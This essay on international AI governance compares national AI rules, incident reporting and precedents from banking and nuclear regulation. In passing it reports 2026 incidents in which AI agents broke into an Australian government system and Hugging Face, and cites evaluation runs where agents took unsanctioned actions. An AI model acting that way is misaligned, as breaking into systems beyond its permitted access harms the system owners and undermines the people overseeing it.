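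It is hard to tell how much the wording matters in practice. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, examined 480 publicly known AI incidents and found no evidence of serious-incident reporting in 82.9 per cent of those they judged to fall under the EU duty. This is weak evidence that companies broke the law, because the study used automated searches of published accounts, companies can report to a regulator without telling the public, and the act's reporting duty for high-risk systems was not yet in force.

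### The United States, the EU and China in late 2026

In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) linked words that tended to appear within fifteen words of each other in official AI policy texts from 2023 to 2025, then measured which words had the most connections. In EU texts, "high risk" had the most connections, terms for product certification procedures were central, and the word closest to "safety" was "health". In American texts, "risk" had the most connections, and "safety" appeared near "robustness" and "reliability". In Chinese texts, the word closest to *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was "stability", and the central terms concerned generated content and its labelling.

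Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU, the United States and China are governing different things under the same names. Word counts can't support a conclusion that strong, since the EU texts they compare include a statute and the American ones include an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. But the pattern fits what each government did before AI. The EU certified products, American agencies regulated sector by sector, and the Chinese authorities controlled what people could publish online.

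The United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law. eTrade for all counts more than 28 states with some kind of AI legislation by the end of 2025. In November 2025, *Is there still a Brussels effect for artificial intelligence?* described the American approach as market-driven, with almost no federal regulation. That description has fit less well since the White House accord of September 2026.

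The EU has the broadest law and has postponed much of it. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and negotiators added rules for general-purpose models after the rise of ChatGPT, according to Fudan University. The rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, were due in August 2026. The EU AI Act Newsletter's *Bridging the Atlantic* (2026) reported that in the spring of 2026 the European Parliament backed new dates of 2 December 2027 for most of these systems and 2 August 2028 for those already covered by EU product-safety law. The earlier date matches the 16-month delay described by eTrade for all.

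The official reason was that companies needed guidance and technical standards that were not ready. World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind* argues that pressure also mattered, citing lobbying by large technology companies and an American commerce secretary who linked tariff relief to changes in digital regulation. Both explanations can be true, since the missing standards gave politicians a publicly defensible reason to do what the companies wanted. In September 2026, the law firm Slaughter and May (2026) found that many of the issues most important to developers were still unclear.

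In China the party-state directs AI policy, combining industrial support with close control. The texts Guo and Zhang studied focus on companies that offer AI services to the public, and on filing those services with the authorities, testing them and labelling what they generate. "Testing a model for safety" could mean quite different things in Beijing and Brussels.

### Can companies live with different rules?

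Conduct can be similar even where laws differ. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's ability to set rules for the world, either because other governments copy its rules or because companies find it easiest to apply them everywhere.

Few governments have copied the EU's AI Act. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* describes Peru as an exception and reports that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar laws. Brazil's bill has been before its legislature for more than three years, and a Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues not to expect a general AI law in Canada. Crum's *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (2025) concludes that the act's influence abroad looks more like governments learning from one another's experiments than like the EU setting the standard.

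Researchers disagree about whether companies will apply EU AI rules outside Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, expected large American companies with high-risk systems to be especially likely to do so. Joel Christoph, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, now doubts this. According to a summary by Schwab and colleagues, Christoph argues that companies rebuilt their systems to meet EU data protection law and then had no reason to run a weaker system elsewhere. With AI, Christoph argues, a company can use the same model everywhere but vary the documents, giving European customers a full risk assessment and everyone else a short notice. M. V. Iradukunda of the ILINA Program disagrees, arguing that the safety measures in the EU's code apply to the model itself and that making a separate model for each market would cost too much, so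 the code will become the worldwide minimum for companies that sign it.

The disagreement depends on how much it costs a company to offer a separate version outside Europe. Suppose a safety measure that the EU requires makes a model slightly less useful, which would cost the company 5 units in lost sales elsewhere. If a second version without the measure costs 30 units to train, test and maintain, the company will sell the safer model everywhere. But if the measure is a filter that costs 1 unit to switch off for customers outside Europe, the company will switch the filter off for them.

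Whether one country's AI rules also protect people elsewhere depends on the duty. A company tests a model and records what its agents do before it has customers in any country, so better testing for the EU's sake also protects Australians. But a company can easily report an incident to one government and not another. In 2026, OpenAI reported one break-in to the EU's AI Office, which administers a reporting duty, and another to Australia through a public tip address. This is what we would expect from Christoph's argument, though it is only one company and two different incidents.

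The forecast of a worldwide minimum also depends on the EU enforcing its rules. The code binds only the companies that sign it, and the recent amendments to the AI Act removed the Commission's power to make a code apply to everyone. But according to The EU AI Act Newsletter's *The August Countdown*, the AI Office can now demand documents and commission independent evaluations of models, so it has some means of checking compliance.

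The two forecasts differ less than they seem to, because Christoph accepts that the most capable models may be an exception if the EU spells out early enough what companies must change in their models. The most likely result is that the leading developers' safety work becomes similar everywhere while their paperwork and reporting differ by country. Christoph warns that companies without clear guidance build their own temporary compliance systems, which are costly to unify later. Slaughter and May's complaint suggests that this may already be happening in Europe.

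### How much is due to AI incidents?

AI incidents probably explain only a small part of the differences. Schwab and colleagues stopped collecting documents on 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and the twenty jurisdictions they compared had already diverged. The largest differences, such as whether the rules are binding and who enforces them, result more from EU membership, existing regulators and ordinary politics. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted some of the most demanding rules, but none has passed them. In Chile, universities, companies and campaigners all opposed the government's text at hearings, and the administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported it.

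Incidents have had the most influence on prohibitions, as the laws on sexual deepfakes show. Even if AI incidents had prompted all 127 prohibitions in the sample, two thirds of the provisions would still need another explanation. Many of the prohibitions also have older roots, since most are about manipulation, children's safety and human rights, where the law already condemned the conduct. A more exact estimate isn't possible because Schwab and colleagues did not record what prompted each provision.

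The incidents of 2026 could still make a difference in areas where governments have no rules. In July 2026 the researchers found that none of the twenty jurisdictions prohibited models from having the ability to carry out cyberattacks, and half had no reporting duty of their own. A government with no existing rule to replace could easily base its first one on whichever incident it is dealing with at the time.

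## Whether later coordination can undo early divergence

Countries that start with different rules can still align them later. Bank supervisors have been trying to do this since 1974 and nuclear regulators since the 1980s, and their experience shows how long it takes and what makes it possible.

### From Herstatt to a common rule

On 26 June 1974 German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a Cologne bank that had lost heavily on currency trading. It was still morning in New York, so banks that had already paid Herstatt in German marks did not get their dollars. Franklin National Bank in the United States failed the same year. Supervisors had paid little attention to banks' international business, and at the end of 1974 the central bank governors of the Group of Ten rich industrial countries created what is now the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision.

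The committee's first important paper, the Concordat of 1975, divided responsibility for supervising a bank's foreign branches and subsidiaries between its home country and the host country. Each country kept its own agencies and rules.

Common rules on capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses, came only after another shock. According to the BIS's *History of the Basel Committee*, the Latin American debt crisis of the early 1980s made the Committee's members worry that the big international banks had too little capital for their risks. Members also wanted to end the advantage of banks in countries with low capital requirements. In January 1987 the American and British authorities proposed a common standard for their two countries, which pressured every country whose banks wanted to do business in New York and London. The Basel Capital Accord followed in July 1988, fourteen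 years after Herstatt, and gave banks until the end of 1992 to comply.

The accord required banks to hold capital worth at least 8 per cent of their assets, weighted by risk. A loan to a company counted in full, a home mortgage counted at half its value, and a loan to the government of a rich country did not count. A bank with $100 million in each therefore had $150 million of weighted assets and needed $12 million of capital.

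Almost every country with internationally active banks adopted this rule, although many had regulated capital in their own way for years. That counts against the strong claim about path dependence. But the accord required less than full harmonisation. It set a minimum, so countries with stricter rules could keep them, and it left national supervisors in charge.

### National versions of Basel III

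The Basel Committee's decisions have no legal force (*Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III*, 2026), so each member has to write them into its own law. The final parts of Basel III, the package that followed the financial crisis of 2007–09, were due on 1 January 2023. The committee reported that by the end of September 2025 the new rules on credit risk were in force in around 80 per cent of the 27 member jurisdictions, but the rules on market risk, meaning losses from trading, were in force in nearly 40 per cent.

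Japan's large banks have applied the Basel package since March 2024, and Switzerland adopted the market-risk rules in 2025. The EU has applied everything except those rules since January 2025. Britain will start in January 2027, two years late, and will let banks use their existing market-risk models for another year. American regulators withdrew their 2023 proposal and issued a new one in March 2026, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). On 1 December the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, Michelle Bowman, told Congress that she expected a final vote by the end of the year, as Schroeder (2026) reported in *Bowman*.

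Some of these governments were waiting for one another. The Bank of England wanted "time for greater clarity to emerge in other jurisdictions", according to GlobalCapital's *UK is wise to be a follower on regulation*. EU law lets the European Commission postpone the market-risk rules for up to two years, and amend them temporarily for up to three, if other countries deviate, because banks in these markets can easily sell across borders, according to the Council of the EU. The Commission used the full two-year postponement, and in June 2026 it adopted a three-year adjustment to offset the extra capital that affected banks would need, subject to objections from the European Parliament and the Council. The Commission attributed the adjustment to delays in other major jurisdictions in *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*.

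At a seminar summarised in Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel III* (2026), one regulator blamed the divergence largely on lobbying by big international banks. Competition between banks, which had helped to produce the 1988 accord, was now slowing Basel III. Still, the remaining differences are mostly in dates and calibration. All members of the Basel Committee measure capital against risk-weighted assets, and between 2012 and 2016 peer reviews led many of them to bring their rules closer to the standard.

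### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 released very little radiation, but about 140,000 people left their homes. The United States then reformed reactor operator training and emergency planning. Other governments studied the American reports, but no treaty followed. The UN-affiliated International Atomic Energy Agency reassessed its voluntary safety standards and in 1982 began sending review teams to plants when governments invited them.

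The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish plant detected the fallout two days later. In response, states adopted two conventions by the end of September. One requires a government to notify others of an accident whose radiation could cross a border, and the other covers emergency assistance.

A historical review in The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and international politics, explains the contrast. Fallout from Chernobyl contaminated other countries, and everyone could trace it to one reactor. The Soviet Union already belonged to the IAEA, whose staff could analyse a reactor accident and draft a treaty. The agency had also published non-binding guidelines on notification and assistance in 1984 and 1985, so the drafters had something to work from.

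After the Three Mile Island accident, the American nuclear industry set up an institute in which plants inspect one another and compare their performance. Operators around the world copied this model after Chernobyl when they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators. A national response can therefore provide a template for international coordination as well as an obstacle to it.

Fukushima complicates any simple lesson. The accident had the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, and the IAEA was by then 54 years old, yet states agreed only on a non-binding action plan. One likely reason is that the 1986 conventions had already filled the most obvious legal gap, much as state laws had in the United States before the Equifax breach.

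### WannaCry and COVID-19

In May 2017 attackers used a program called WannaCry to encrypt the files on more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, and demanded payment in bitcoin. The program exploited a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier, and it spread until a researcher disabled it by buying a web domain. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) put the cost to Britain's National Health Service at £92 million.

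Britain centralised its response to cyber crises after the WannaCry attack. The attack changed little internationally, which Wilkinson and colleagues attribute to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction. They credit WannaCry with clarifying that states should not attack hospitals and other critical infrastructure, but the UN norms they cite date from 2015, two years before the attack.

COVID-19 caused global harm on a scale that WannaCry did not, with an estimated 19.2 to 36.3 million excess deaths. An international institution, the World Health Organization (WHO), was already in place, but it had no power to enforce its advice. Governments disputed where the virus came from, and rich countries bought up the vaccines. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that the pandemic left little or no lasting international machinery. The Option Space is slightly more positive, because the WHO's Pandemic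 Agreement of 2025 is the first binding global treaty on pandemic preparedness. But the agreement took more than three years to negotiate, the United States did not take part, and the parties did not resolve how to share pathogens.

### Two views of the next AI crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues think binding global rules on AI are close to impossible under present conditions. The United States and China each want an advantage over the other, and China will not let outsiders inspect its models' weights. International bodies cannot enforce anything, and private companies have most of the money and information. A serious crisis may therefore offer the only chance to agree on such rules, and because that chance would pass quickly, governments should draft agreements now.

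Wilkinson and colleagues cite an amendment to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as a precedent. An American-led draft on gradually reducing the use of hydrofluorocarbons, a class of refrigerant gases, existed years before it had political support, and states adopted the amendment in 2016. For AI, they recommend settling a draft's scope and main obligations in advance, dividing the rest into modules to suit different crises, and relying on existing bodies for enforcement.

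However, settling the main obligations requires much of the agreement that they consider out of reach. They answer that states can agree on a text without committing to it. That seems realistic for a duty to notify other governments of an incident, but much less so for inspections of model weights. There is also a risk, which Romano saw in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, that legislators in a hurry will adopt whatever draft is available whether or not it fits the failure.

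The Option Space puts more weight on what has to be in place before a shock. It lists five conditions that make an international agreement more likely: a capable institution, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, aligned political interests and a ready solution. It predicts that AI will fit these conditions badly and recommends building capacity through smaller incidents instead of waiting for a large one. It also notes that governments negotiated the Antarctic and Outer Space treaties before any disaster, though it says AI would probably be harder.

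Both views rest on a few famous cases. With five conditions and four cases, almost any outcome can be explained afterward, and The Option Space calls its list a rough map. Herstatt, which it did not study, is a useful check. The harm crossed borders and the cause was clear. The central bank governors already met regularly at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, but nobody had a common capital rule ready. The governors set up a committee that same year, but a capital rule came only after the next crisis, which fits the list well.

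Banking and nuclear safety each needed two shocks, and the institutions set up after the first were useful after the second. This is closer to the advice in The Option Space than to the idea of a single opportunity, although Wilkinson and colleagues also stress that crises rarely create new institutions.

### The agent incidents of 2026 against the conditions

| Condition | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | COVID-19 | AI agent break-ins of 2026 |
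|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable institution | IAEA | IAEA | WHO, with weak powers | None with both expertise and wide membership |
| Clear cause | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes, once developers had checked their records |
| Harm across borders | None | Severe | Severe | Slight |
| Aligned interests | Little reason to act together | Enough | Weak | Weak |
| Solution ready | Mainly domestic | Guidelines to build on | Partly | Partly, for reporting |
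| Binding international result | None | Two conventions in five months | One limited treaty, in 2025 | None by early December |

The cause was clearer than The Option Space expected for AI, where it warned that blame might be hard to divide between a model, the company that deployed it and an attacker. In the Medicare case OpenAI identified its own agent, and Britain's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions by agents in ten of its evaluation runs, as Schwab and colleagues note. But this depended on the developers and testers having records and being willing to disclose them. An agent built on a downloaded model and run by a stranger would be much harder to trace.

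The harm was far too small to force governments to coordinate. An American company's agent broke into an Australian government system, but the damage was slight and Australia could respond with its own law. The main governments also disagreed on their approach, since the United States preferred voluntary commitments while the European Union was preparing cases against American companies.

Three Mile Island is therefore the closest of the earlier cases. If the comparison holds, the most important international effect of the 2026 incidents may be the national designs they leave behind, such as the American definition of a control incident or Australia's planned regulator. These could become templates after a worse incident, or they could become entrenched as separate systems before one occurs.

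### What coordination exists

In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, published a common reporting framework for AI incidents, with 29 criteria for describing what happened. No government has to use it. The OECD also runs a framework under the G7's Hiroshima process through which companies can voluntarily publish reports on how they manage risks. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest building on the Hiroshima framework to agree on the minimum information companies should share in a crisis.

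Government institutes that test AI models formed an international network in 2024, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members work together on benchmarks and tests, and some have access to the leading developers' models. The network is the best candidate for the technical half of the IAEA's role, but it cannot draft law or give orders, and China is not a member. Wilkinson and colleagues propose giving the institutes a formal role in crisis response, starting with rapid-response teams among allies.

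On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. They include the developers of the agents in the Medicare and Hugging Face break-ins, but not the United States, China, Meta or Google, which had kept its own model's break-ins quiet for nearly two months. The promise to share alerts also does not settle which incidents are serious enough to share, and California and the EU differ on that.

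Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported. The call is not binding. The UN has set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the UN's need for consensus limits agreements to what the most reluctant state will accept.

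The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI binds the states that ratify it. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law but creates no common channel for reporting incidents. Schwab and colleagues report that eleven states from outside the Council helped negotiate it, five of them Latin American and none African.

### Cheap and costly differences

Differences in report format are the easiest to remove. If five regulators each require a report that takes 40 hours to prepare, and 30 of those hours are spent on facts they all need, such as what the agent did and when, five separate reports take 200 hours. A shared form with a short national supplement for each regulator takes 30 + 5 × 10 = 80 hours, and no legislature has to change its definition of a serious incident.

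Different deadlines are nearly as easy to reconcile. A company can meet the shortest one and send the same report everywhere, as American firms do with breach notification letters. A government that wants more time for investigation can ask for a brief first notice and a full report later.

Definitions are harder to align, because they reflect what a government thinks is worth preventing. California's definition covers deaths, injuries and financial damage, while the EU's also covers breaches of fundamental rights. Neither would willingly give up its own definition, but they could agree to accept a report on any event that met either one. This would add to companies' duties without repealing anything. Definitions will also be easier to align where they are in guidance than where several legislatures have copied them into statutes, as New York and Illinois have done with California's.

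Changing which agency is in charge is much harder, because existing agencies have staff, budgets and allies. In South Korea, a plan to unify the rules on cybersecurity stalled over the powers of the intelligence service. Liability rules are also hard to align, since they affect courts, insurers and victims' rights. An Australian offence of failing to prevent harm from a model would have no obvious American equivalent. Licensing may be the hardest to coordinate, because it would let one government stop another country's companies from releasing a product at all.

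Bank supervisors mostly avoided these fights. The Concordat kept national agencies separate and assigned each one parts of an international bank to supervise. Under a similar arrangement for AI, the developer's home government would oversee training and testing, while other governments would oversee how companies use the models on their territory.

### Tools that lower the cost

Under *mutual recognition*, each country accepts compliance with an equivalent foreign rule as compliance with its own, so neither has to repeal anything. In the invented example of a common standard worth 12 units, a country with eight national rules would lose 4 units by replacing them, because each replacement costs 2. If recognition gave it 9 of the 12 units and adapting each rule cost half a unit, it would gain 9 − 4 = 5. California's AI safety law has a one-sided version of this. The state may designate a federal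 reporting rule as equivalent, and a developer that follows the federal rule then satisfies California's as well.

If countries recognize each other's rules, companies may choose the most lenient regulator, so countries need a way to check that the rules are equivalent. The Basel Committee's peer reviews do this for bank rules, and they have persuaded governments to correct their own laws even though the Committee cannot compel them to.

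Expiry clauses could help countries converge if they took effect at the same time, which is a different use from the one Romano had in mind. A government that must rewrite a rule anyway saves little by keeping the old text, so the switching cost falls as the expiry date approaches. If three countries' AI rules all lapsed in 2030, all three would be free to change at once, which would not happen if the rules lapsed in 2029, 2031 and 2033. The EU's temporary relief on market risk similarly gives the Commission until the end of 2029 to see what other countries do before it settles on a long-term approach. But that relief came after two years of postponement, so temporary measures can also follow one another indefinitely.

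Shared templates are most useful to countries that have not yet written a rule. Australia plans to legislate in 2027 but has not yet defined an AI incident, and ten of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied had no reporting duty. These governments could adopt a common form and definition with almost no need to change existing rules. Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close such gaps at home before they agree on which AI capabilities to ban.

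A template can also start small. The Montreal Protocol began with limited cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals and tightened them later, and the Basel committee meant its accord to evolve too. An AI agreement could begin with a duty to notify, like the one in the Chernobyl convention. A government that learned that a company's agent had broken into a foreign system would have to tell the country concerned.

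All these tools work best if the developer's home government has binding powers, and most leading developers outside China are American. In early December 2026, no federal law clearly required them to report a break-in. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, has a reporting law, but the US Constitution bars states from signing treaties. California could still usefully exchange reports with foreign regulators informally or recognise their forms, but only the federal government could promise other countries that American companies will report.
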